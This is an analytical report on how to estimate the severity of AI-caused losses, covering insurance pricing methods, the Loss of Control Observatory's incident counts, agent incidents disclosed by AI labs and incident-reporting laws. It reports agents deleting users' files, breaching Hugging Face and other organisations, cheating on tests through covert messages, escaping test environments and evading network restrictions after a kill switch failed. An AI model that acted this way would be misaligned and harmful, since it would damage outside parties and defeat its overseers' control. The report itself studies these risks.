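Experts choose ε and the weight of the tail, and analysts revise both as the AI system is used. Perrier also describes a simpler version, in which the analyst starts with the old system's distribution and re-estimates its parameters as AI data arrive. If a test shows that the distribution no longer fits, the analyst switches to one with a heavier tail. Analysts can then combine the separate stages of a business process in a simulation to see how a failure in one affects the rest.

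This is a sensible way to describe ordinary failures, which an old system and a new one may share. But the borrowed data barely affect the estimates of the largest losses, which depend on the experts' choices. Suppose one task in a thousand ends in an extreme failure that costs at least $100,000, and that such failures follow a power law. An analyst could defend either bank losses or data breaches as similar enough to AI failures to supply the exponent. With the bank exponent of 1.5, the chance that a task causes a loss above $100 million is about one in 32 million. With the data breach exponent of 0.7, it is about one in 126,000, or 250 times as high.

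New data would correct a wrong choice only slowly. If one task in a thousand ends in an extreme failure, an analyst would need about 25,000 tasks to observe 25 such failures, and the standard error of α would still be a fifth of its value. Tests of fit may also miss the error. If a model describes 99.9% of tasks correctly and misses the extreme ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the model's cumulative distribution and the data's, will be only about 0.001. Detecting a gap that small would take on the order of a million tasks. Perrier also mentions the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tail and should need fewer tasks.

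Perrier demonstrates the methods on a simulated logistics business with demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. The simulation shows how to do the calculation, but it does not test whether real AI losses follow any of the borrowed distributions.

### Cyber incidents as a guide to AI agents

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to price the losses that AI agents could cause. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. For each task, the method scores the agent's actions by features such as whether they are reversible and how much data they affect. It then combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance policy to estimate the expected claim.

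Xu and colleagues checked whether their categories of loss were realistic against 10,037 incidents from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of cyber incidents. They used fixed rules to match each incident to kinds of loss that an AI agent might also cause, such as exposure of private data, fraud or disruption of operations. All but one incident matched at least one category, and 93.1% matched exposure of private data or secrets.

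The near-perfect match is little evidence about the rare, very large losses, because broad categories can cover almost any incident. A category can include a kind of harm without showing how often an agent would cause it or how large the loss would be. Xu and colleagues describe the exercise as a check of their categories, not as an estimate of how often agents will cause claims.

Xu and colleagues rely on 31 public events for the loss amounts, mostly conventional cyber-attacks and software failures. The smallest loss is the $812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and the largest is the projected $2.3 billion cost of the cyber-attack on Change Healthcare. These events show that losses can vary widely, but the researchers chose them, so the proportions of small and large losses have no statistical meaning. Only two events concern finance, where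 Xu and colleagues expect the heaviest losses.

The main results depend on assumed losses. In a simulation, pricing each task individually reduced the average error to $569, from $17,700 with a single price for everyone. Xu and colleagues had themselves specified the failure rates and severities that determined the correct price. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, but assigned the dollar losses by rule. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 such loss labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but can't confirm the amounts. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test the method on past insurance claims for AI agents because no claims history exists.

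Their paper also gives a mathematical reason why cyber incidents may be a poor model for agents. Many customers can use the same AI model, and a faulty update could affect all of them at once. Suppose the average claim is $1,000 in a normal year and $50,000 in a year with a faulty update, and that the chance of a faulty update is 1% a year. If customers' losses were independent, the average claim would become more predictable as an insurer gained customers. With a shared fault, the standard deviation of the average claim stays close to $4,900 however many customers there are. A database that lists each affected organisation separately would show many moderate losses and could hide the fact that a single event caused them.

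### Scenarios with underwriters' estimates

Some catastrophes have never happened in any field, so there is no loss data to borrow. American insurers already face this problem with terrorism. A government programme sends them a detailed description of an imagined attack and asks how much it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta, and the description specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

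*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar procedure for advanced AI. One group writes a scenario, and a group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost on average. An agency multiplies the two numbers and adds the result to an estimate based on past events. It then publishes the total and commissions the next scenario. Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is meant to stop a vivid story from influencing the numbers.

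The proposal has a clear advantage over extrapolating from a database, because it can include unprecedented kinds of harm. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues also expect it to moderate exaggerated fears. Someone who has to describe each step of a catastrophe and show the description to professional risk analysts may find the event less likely than it seemed.

The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, since insurers mainly estimate the size of their losses. Probabilities are harder to estimate because a bomb has almost no chance of going off on the exact corner and at the exact hour a scenario describes. Underwriters would have to judge the probability of all similar attacks, and if a later scenario described another attack of the same type, the agency might count the same probability twice. *Dark Speculation* notes that analysts can add up the probabilities of events only if the events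 don't overlap, but applying this rule to scenarios would take careful judgement.

The paper's mathematical model assumes that underwriters' errors average zero, which is doubtful for losses that could span several orders of magnitude. If half the underwriters guess ten times too high and half guess ten times too low, their errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but their average guess is still about five times the true loss. Holding more rounds would not remove this error. The paper accepts that without an actual catastrophe, there would be nothing to check the estimates against.

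The model also assumes that mean losses are finite and that a moment-generating function gives their moments. Taken literally, the second assumption excludes power laws and lognormals, because a moment-generating function exists only if the tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues write that the wider mathematical framework can handle distributions with extreme losses. But multiplying frequency by mean cost would still fail for any harm without a finite mean.

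The paper finds that analysts who ignore imagined catastrophes underestimate the expected loss, but it measures the shortfall against its own procedure's estimate, which includes those catastrophes by definition. The result therefore can't show that the procedure is more accurate. Showing that would require comparing underwriters' forecasts with the AI losses that later occur, and the case for the proposal is so far theoretical.

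### The case for giving no tail figure

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) argues against producing a number when the data can't support one. R-BED is a proposed method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. It separates the expected loss, which is an average, from the stressed loss, which is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. The organisation must list the scenario's assumptions but doesn't need to assign the scenario a probability.

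Risk managers often summarise a tail with two further measures. Value at risk is a loss that only a small share of cases, such as 1%, exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst cases. Under R-BED, an organisation may report such measures only if it has a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise it reports stress scenarios and bounds. If severe or irreversible harm is possible, a low expected loss can't replace a stress scenario.

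The mathematics of power laws supports this caution. For a power law with exponent α above 1, the expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk. That is three times the value at risk if α is 1.5 and eleven times if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite. For deepfake frauds above $500,000, the 95% interval for α ran from 0.17 to 1.06, before any correction for selective reporting. An expected shortfall calculated from those cases would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions, but readers might mistake it for a measurement.

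However, some decisions require a probability. A company may know that a failure could cost $1 billion and still not know how much to spend on preventing it. The expected loss is $1 million a year if the failure has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, but only $1,000 if the chance is one in a million. An insurer has to choose a premium, and an organisation that refuses to estimate the risk will still choose a safety budget, which implies some view of the probability. An analyst could calculate the result for several plausible exponents and show the whole range, as the bank study did when it reported capital needs of between $600 million and $4 billion.

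Whether the bank estimate is defensible depends on the standard applied. It was stable across thresholds and similar in two databases, but it rested on an assumed power law and on reporting probabilities that do not match the data. A strict reader would reject it, though a regulator who needs a number might accept it. Srivastava acknowledges that R-BED has no empirical validation yet, so there is no evidence that organisations using it make better decisions.

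The bounds in R-BED are useful because they require few assumptions. If one safeguard fails in 10% of cases and another in 20%, an analyst who assumes independence would expect both to fail in 2% of cases. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 10%. An organisation that runs 2,995 trials without a failure can also say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

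A bound on the failure rate limits the expected loss only if the loss from each failure is also limited. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds, and separate software blocks any refund above $500. A failure rate below one in a thousand would then keep the expected loss below 50 cents per refund. If the agent handled 10,000 refunds a day and all of them failed together, the company would lose at most $5 million that day, whatever the shape of the loss distribution's tail.

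## AI agents and whether the largest incidents are growing

The previous sections treated the severity distribution as fixed, with incident records showing it more or less accurately, but AI agents could change the distribution itself. An agent can delete files, spend money or break into a computer before anyone has read its output, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. In the summer of 2026, record-setting incidents involving agents made headlines, but journalists mixed up four claims that need different data.

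| Claim | Effect on the severity distribution | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| There are more agent incidents | None | Complete counts |
| There are more incidents per unit of use | None | Counts and the amount of use |
| The typical incident is more severe | The whole curve moves to larger sizes | Losses from a fair sample of incidents |
| The tail is heavier | α falls | Many large losses with known amounts |

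A growing number of million-dollar losses is not enough to show that the tail has become heavier. If every agent incident cost twice as much as before, the number of incidents above any fixed amount in the tail would rise by a factor of 2^α, or 2.3 if α is 1.2. But α, which measures how fast the curve falls, would stay the same.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The most widely quoted count of agent incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a prototype that searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or expressions of shock. It kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, since these may contain a transcript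 of what the AI did. One language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, and a second scored the rest from 0 to 9 based on their text and screenshots. The researchers took the posts that scored at least 5, merged duplicates, removed experiments and counted the rest as incidents.

The researchers define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. But a case needs only clear evidence of behaviour related to scheming to count as an incident, and that behaviour can be open disobedience. For example, an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after several commands to stop qualifies, even though it hid nothing.

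Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the software collected about 3.4 million posts. Of these, 183,420 passed the first filter and 895 scored 5 or more, leaving 698 separate incidents. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold.

Because so few posts qualify, a low error rate could produce many false incidents. If the second model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in 400 of the posts that deserved less, it would add about 456 false incidents, about half of the 895. A constant error rate can't explain the growth, though. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the same error rate would produce only about 112 in the last month.

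Merging duplicates is also difficult when one story spreads widely. One case, in which an agent deleted a researcher's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. In another group, about the coding tool Replit, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted five posts as five incidents. Yet they describe one of these posts as a round-up of several agents' failures and two as later reports of events already in the group. They accept that the total may be slightly too high or too low.

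The Observatory's latest figures appeared in the press at the end of August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July a record. However, the prototype had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. Unless the July total was well above 300, it was about the same as that earlier count, and June, with a little over 150, was a low month. The year's average of about 200 a month also fits a fluctuating count better than one that doubles steadily. The jump from June to July is too large to be chance if people reported the incidents independently, but a change in the search method, a popular new product or a burst of publicity could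 have produced it.

### How much harm the agents did

No published figure shows how many of the 1,600 incidents caused serious harm. The second language model scores the harm in each post from none to catastrophic, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues' findings do not include the number of incidents at each level. The researchers describe most of the harm as limited, low-severity or easy to reverse, with a few moderately severe exceptions, and they found no catastrophic incident. Dalmacija Danas (2026), a Croatian news site, also reports that most of the cases up to August did no serious harm.

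In one of the milder cases, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. In more serious cases, an agent deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and client work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. Only one of the paper's main examples of harm includes a dollar amount. An agent that managed a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to someone who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. The transfer was 5.2% of all the tokens, and the price then fell by 60%. If the $270,000 reflects the price before the fall, the holders lost about $3 million on paper, so estimates of this incident's severity can differ more than tenfold depending on whether an analyst counts the transfer or the holders' losses.

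The score from 0 to 9 mainly rates how strong the evidence of scheming is, so it doesn't measure harm. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code. The most serious allegation in the data is in a lawsuit that links a chatbot to a murder-suicide, but the researchers are unsure whether that case involved scheming.

According to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, agents' deception and departures from human intentions appear to be getting more severe. This may matter for other reasons, but it does not show that the typical incident does more harm. An agent can deceive its user more elaborately without doing more damage, and it can destroy a database through a simple mistake.

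### What the laboratories have disclosed

The Observatory depends on what users choose to post. AI companies can search their own logs, and from July 2026 they disclosed incidents with victims outside the company.

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents reached the company's production servers while looking for answers to a test. About 700 agents took part, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Profile's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to 22 July.

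Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes two further cases. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and read non-public files, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. The company also found 53 instances in which images users had given ChatGPT ended up on public hosting sites.

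Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests dated back to April and that harmful code from one model ran on 15 systems.

| Event | Scale | Known harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
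| Hugging Face | About 700 agents, one company | Intrusion into production servers | About 9 days after the attack ended |
| Medicare portal | One government portal | Access to non-public files | 84 days before the agency knew |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations | Intrusions, and harmful code on 15 systems | Three to four months for the earliest |
| ChatGPT images | 53 instances | Users' images on public sites | Not stated |

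None of these accounts includes a loss in dollars, so an analyst could not add these events to the nine losses used earlier. The accounts do show that agents can harm people who never chose to use them, but they don't establish whether the harm was larger than in earlier AI incidents. For comparison, the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and ten entries in the MIT tracker have the highest rating for financial harm, though those ratings are doubtful.

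Late disclosure makes recent trends hard to read. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* notes that companies announced most such incidents weeks or months after they happened. The incidents cluster between July and September when sorted by date of disclosure, but some move back into the spring when sorted by date of occurrence. Sorting by occurrence also makes the most recent months look quieter than they were, because incidents from those months have not yet been disclosed.

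Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These include both failed and successful attempts, and tests in which a company was trying to make its model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the company.

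This is roughly ten times as many events as the AIID has ever collected, but the two numbers count different things. AIID editors would often leave out a case where a model tried and failed to escape a sealed test environment, because a safeguard worked. The internal number also grows with the amount of testing. Mills points out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate can produce tens of thousands of incidents. With 500,000 runs, 20,000 incidents would mean a failure rate of 4%. If a company doubled its testing and the failure rate stayed the same, it would find 40,000.

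### Whether agents fail more often per use

The Observatory has no denominator for calculating an incident rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead compare their incident count with two other counts of posts on X. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew faster than both, so an increase in people complaining about AI does not by itself explain the rise.

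But complaints are a poor measure of use. During those five months, companies released several models designed to work as agents, and OpenClaw, a free tool for running personal agents, appeared in November. If agent use grew about fivefold between the first month and the last, that alone would account for the increase. Growth that fast is plausible for a technology that many users were trying for the first time. The researchers say they can't tell whether the increase came from more use, a stronger tendency to misbehave, or a change in what people report.

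Developers could calculate the failure rate, because they have records of both failures and successes. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes searching real conversations for scheming, dividing the number of cases by the number of conversations, and plotting how egregious the cases are. The plot would show how severity is distributed across a known number of conversations, which no public database of agent incidents does. It would still rank cases by behaviour rather than harm unless someone followed up each case to find out what harm it caused.

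Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but in those tests it could not complete the task any other way. The rate therefore can't be multiplied by the number of ordinary tasks to estimate how many escape attempts occur in everyday use. If Anthropic ran the same tests with the same monitoring on each new model, the rate would be more useful for comparisons over time. A rise from 1.5% to 3% would then be good evidence that agents were trying to escape more often in that situation.

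### When many agents fail together

The 700 agents at Hugging Face did not fail independently. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of OpenAI's technical report, the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. A flaw introduced in training is present in every copy of a model. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a separate case in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test.

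When AI agents fail together, incidents are more severe even if the expected harm stays the same. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a one in a thousand chance per day of causing a $1,000 loss. If they fail independently, there will be about one loss a day, and a day with ten or more losses should occur about once in nine million days. If instead all the agents fail together on one day in a thousand, the company still loses an average of $1,000 a day, but over a thousand days it has one incident of $1 million instead of about a thousand incidents of $1,000.

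If one million-dollar incident replaced a thousand small ones with the same total harm, a database built from news would probably record the large incident and miss most of the small ones, so recorded harm would rise although total harm had not. The incident count would also depend on the database's editors, who could count the Hugging Face attack once or, in principle, once for each of the 700 agents involved. Counting it 700 times would make a trend study misleading, because 700 agents provide little more evidence than one about how often such flaws arise.

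Agents could also make the tail itself heavier, if the harm grows until someone stops it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rates loss of control by severity and by persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. A simple model connects the two. Let harm start at x₀ and double every d hours, as it might if agents recruited other agents or spread to new computers. Let the time until someone stops it follow an exponential distribution with mean T. The final harm then exceeds x with probability

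P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^α, where α = d / (T·ln 2).

This is a power law, although neither the growth of harm nor the time people take to stop it follows one. If harm doubles every hour and people take an hour on average to stop it, α is 1.44. If they take two hours, α is 0.72 and the mean harm is infinite unless harm has a natural limit. Faster agents shorten the doubling time d, which lowers α just as slower human responses do.

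An incident on 20 September shows why it matters how quickly an agent is stopped. An OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. If harm had been doubling every hour, the extra delay would have made it 5.7 times as large, though nothing suggests that it was doubling.

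Most known agent failures do not fit the model. An agent that deletes a database, for example, does all its damage at once, and the size of the loss depends on what the database contained. The model describes one way agents could produce a heavier tail, but the available records are too sparse to show whether they have.

### Why a new record proves little

Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had seen. Some people at OpenAI regard it as a one-off, because the tests were unusual and involved an unreleased model. Other executives and safety researchers have limited confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. One record incident can't settle this disagreement, because new records keep appearing as any list of incidents grows.

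The size of the effect follows from the power law. With n incidents in a year, the largest has an even chance of exceeding

M ≈ x_min · (n / ln 2)^(1/α).

The AIID had 233 incidents for 2024 and, on the higher of two counts, 362 for 2025. If α is 1 in both years, M rises from about 336 to about 522 times x_min, an increase of 55%. The increase would be 88% with an α of 0.7 and 34% with an α of 1.5. In each case, the typical worst incident of the year becomes larger even though the severity distribution stays the same.

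The chance that the largest incident falls in a given period doesn't depend on α. If all 595 incidents come from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest falls in 2025 is 362/595, or 61%. The AIID's editors created about a third of their entries between June 2025 and September 2026. Even if AI incidents had never become more severe, there would be about a one in three chance that these entries included the largest incident in the database.

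Heavy tails also produce records that beat the old one by a wide margin. With an α of 1 and the same two yearly counts, the worst incident of the second year has a 13% chance of being at least ten times as large as the worst of the first. Such a jump would be almost impossible under an exponential distribution, and people who are used to quantities that vary little may read a tenfold increase as proof that something has changed.

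### How much data a trend test needs

To find out whether the tail has become heavier, an analyst would estimate α for an early and a late period and compare the two. Each estimate has a standard error of about α/√k, where k is the number of tail events in that period. Suppose the true value fell from 1.5 to 1.2, which would roughly double the share of harm in the top 1% of incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst would need

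k = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1.5² + 1.2²) / (1.5 − 1.2)² ≈ 320

tail events in each period. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table applies the same formula to other changes.

| α in the early period | α in the late period | Tail events needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 320 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 2,080 |

If the tail is the largest tenth of incidents, 320 tail events in each period require 3,200 incidents with known losses per period. At the 2025 rate, the AIID would need almost nine years to collect 3,200 entries, and few of its entries state a loss. Even 25 tail events in each period would be far more than anyone has for AI agents. With that many, the chance of detecting a fall from 1.5 to 1.2 is about 12%, so finding no change would be almost no evidence that none had occurred.

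Testing whether the typical incident has become more severe takes fewer incidents than testing whether the largest have. If losses are lognormal with a σ of 2, about 130 known losses in each period give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the median. The Observatory collects more than 130 incidents in most months, so a modest effort to find out how much each one cost would make the test possible.

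Both tests assume that reporting stays the same, but reporting on agents has clearly changed. If journalists became more interested in the most dramatic agent failures and β, the steepness of reporting, rose by 0.3, a constant α of 1.5 would appear to fall to 1.2, and a test with 320 events per period would confirm the false trend. Closer monitoring inside companies has the opposite effect because it finds mostly small incidents, which lowers the median and can make the tail look lighter even while the largest incidents are getting worse.

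### Near misses and the effect of closer monitoring

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that minor incidents are valuable as warnings, in the way that reports of near misses in aviation reveal problems before an aircraft crashes. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applies a similar idea in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which sets out five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of trouble, level 1 means signs only in research, and level 2 means isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from the summer at level 2. The levels depend on where the signs appear and how many there are, so they can rise without any increase in harm.

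The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI's models had been leaving one another messages since May, and that employees had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour weeks before the attack. Taking those signs seriously might have prevented it. But we know about them because investigators looked back after the attack. If companies have tens of thousands of problematic episodes to examine, most of which led to nothing, the same signs would also have raised many false alarms.

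To forecast severe harm from a count of near misses, an analyst needs to know what share of them lead to severe harm. None of the Observatory's first 698 incidents was a catastrophe, which is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 230. The real rate per incident is probably far lower, because everyone would hear of a catastrophe, while most small failures are never posted on X. Without a better estimate, an analyst can't tell whether a doubling of near misses means that a large risk has doubled or that a negligible one has. The risk could also be unchanged, if new safeguards stop more of the failures before they do harm.

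There is a strong case that attention explains the recent rise in some of the counts. Anthropic found its three breaches because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. The AI Incident Database (2026), in its round-up of the 148 entries added from May to July, has a separate category for agents that act on accounts, money or infrastructure. That category covers "adversarial and evaluation contexts", so some tests now enter a record that used to consist mainly of failures in ordinary use. When a press story about 300 incidents reported the Observatory's July figures, the OECD monitor added the story as another incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

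Greater attention is unlikely to explain all of the rise in reported incidents. The Observatory's count rose almost fivefold by March, months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it grew faster than discussion of AI on the same network. The breaches of outside organisations also took place, regardless of how investigators found them. Agents with broad access to other people's computers were rare until recently, so it is reasonable to believe that incidents of this kind have become more common. There is no comparable evidence that the typical incident does more harm than before, and nobody has the loss figures needed to tell whether the tail of very large losses has changed.

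The Observatory could test part of the explanation by publishing its daily counts for July. If the rise began before 22 July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, that disclosure cannot have caused it. If it began a few days later, users may simply have become more willing to post.

Near misses are more useful when engineers study them one at a time. The failure of the kill switch on 20 September did no known harm, but it exposed a fault that could have mattered a great deal in a worse incident, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models afterwards. Engineers could learn from it without estimating how many similar events go unreported. Near misses could also improve the estimate of the tail if companies recorded how long each one ran before someone stopped it. In the model of growing harm, α depends on that time, and a company can measure the time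 in a thousand harmless incidents without waiting for a severe one.

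## Mandatory reporting and the data it would produce

AI companies have many of the figures that the previous calculations lacked. They keep logs of failures, know how much people use their systems and sometimes learn what an incident cost. Until recently they could mostly decide what to disclose, but laws in the European Union, California and New York now require, or soon will require, some of them to report serious incidents to the authorities. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Whether that evidence includes the severity distribution depends on which incidents companies must report, what they must say about them and how much becomes public.

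### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses benefit claims. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Developers report incidents with these models to the AI Office. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover those incidents.

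California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The table's European entries draw on the European Commission's *Article 73* and the definition of a serious incident in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The Californian entries come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

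| Duty | Who reports | Events that qualify | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
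| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes; any injury from loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
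| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Amendments in 2026 postponed the European rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply first to uses such as recruitment and benefits, and then to AI built into regulated products in August 2028. Article 73 will probably produce few reports, if any, before then.

Even after 2028, Article 73 reports alone will not show how many deaths AI causes in Europe. Makers of medical devices, and some other providers with equivalent reporting duties, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because other rules already cover deaths and injuries. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside the article because they have their own approval rules. To count the deaths, an analyst would have to combine several official lists and remove the duplicates.

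Most of the large cases in earlier sections would not qualify under any of these laws. Arup lost $25.6 million to human fraudsters, and the largest known cost of an AIID incident, General Motors' $478 million, is less than half of California's property threshold. A case like the Dutch benefits scandal probably would qualify, because Article 73 covers systems that assess benefit claims and includes breaches of fundamental rights among the harms to be reported.

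### What a fixed threshold adds

Analysts using news-based records have to guess the point at which reporting becomes complete. If the law sets a reporting threshold and companies comply, analysts know which incidents are missing and can use the threshold as u in the Hill estimator, without estimating β.

If companies comply fully and incidents occur independently, even a year without reports would show, with 95% confidence, that there are fewer than three qualifying incidents a year on average. If companies report only half of the qualifying incidents, the limit rises to six. A news database with no billion-dollar losses doesn't support such a limit, because journalists may not have learned how much an incident cost.

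These advantages depend on everyone applying the same threshold. The EU definition refers to "serious harm to property" without giving an amount, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies uniform assessment of the threshold as a key difficulty. Suppose half of the companies report losses above $100,000 and the other half report only those above $1 million. If α is 1 and an analyst uses $100,000 as the threshold for all of them, the estimate of α will be about 0.83, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. The economists had the same problem with bank losses, where each loss had its own hidden threshold.

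Exemptions also create gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) shows this with American data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

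### When few events qualify

California's property threshold is clear but very high. If α is 1, there are a thousand times as many incidents above $1 million as above $1 billion. Suppose one incident a year exceeds $1 billion. An analyst would need 25 years of reports to estimate α with a standard error of 0.2. Reports of every loss above $1 million would give a standard error of about 0.03 after one year.

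California's threshold for injuries is much lower, but only for some causes. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if one person is hurt. If no one is hurt, the developer need not report even $900 million of property damage unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Pooling all reports would therefore mix events that had to meet very different minimum levels of harm.

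The attack on Hugging Face shows how much SB 53's reporting threshold can exclude. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold. The attack caused no known injuries and no known loss near $1 billion. It could still have qualified if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls, but SB 53 counts such deception only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

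In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If California also made such conduct reportable, the state would receive reports of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, regardless of how much the attacks cost.

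The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that does not monitor for incidents can comply with the deadline and still report nothing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

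These laws mostly leave out near misses. The EU's definition requires actual harm, as do all of California's provisions except the one on deception. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Suppose one near miss in 300 leads to serious harm. If the underlying danger doubled, near misses might rise from 300 to 600 a year and serious incidents from one to two, on average. The rise in near misses would be clear, but two serious incidents in a year would be weak evidence, because two or more would occur in about a quarter of years even if the danger had not changed. The comparison holds only if near misses keep leading to harm at the same rate and companies keep recording them in the same way.

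### Figures and compliance so far

No official counts appear to be available under any of the four duties. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) lets developers and the public submit confidential reports through its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the page does not show how many the office has received. Cal OES must publish its first annual summary by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

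That summary will contain only anonymous, aggregated information, and California exempts the original reports from its public records law. The office must review every report from a developer and may also review reports from the public. If it publishes one total for both, readers will not know how many incidents were reported by developers, who have a duty to report. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the European Commission but does not require anyone to publish the reports.

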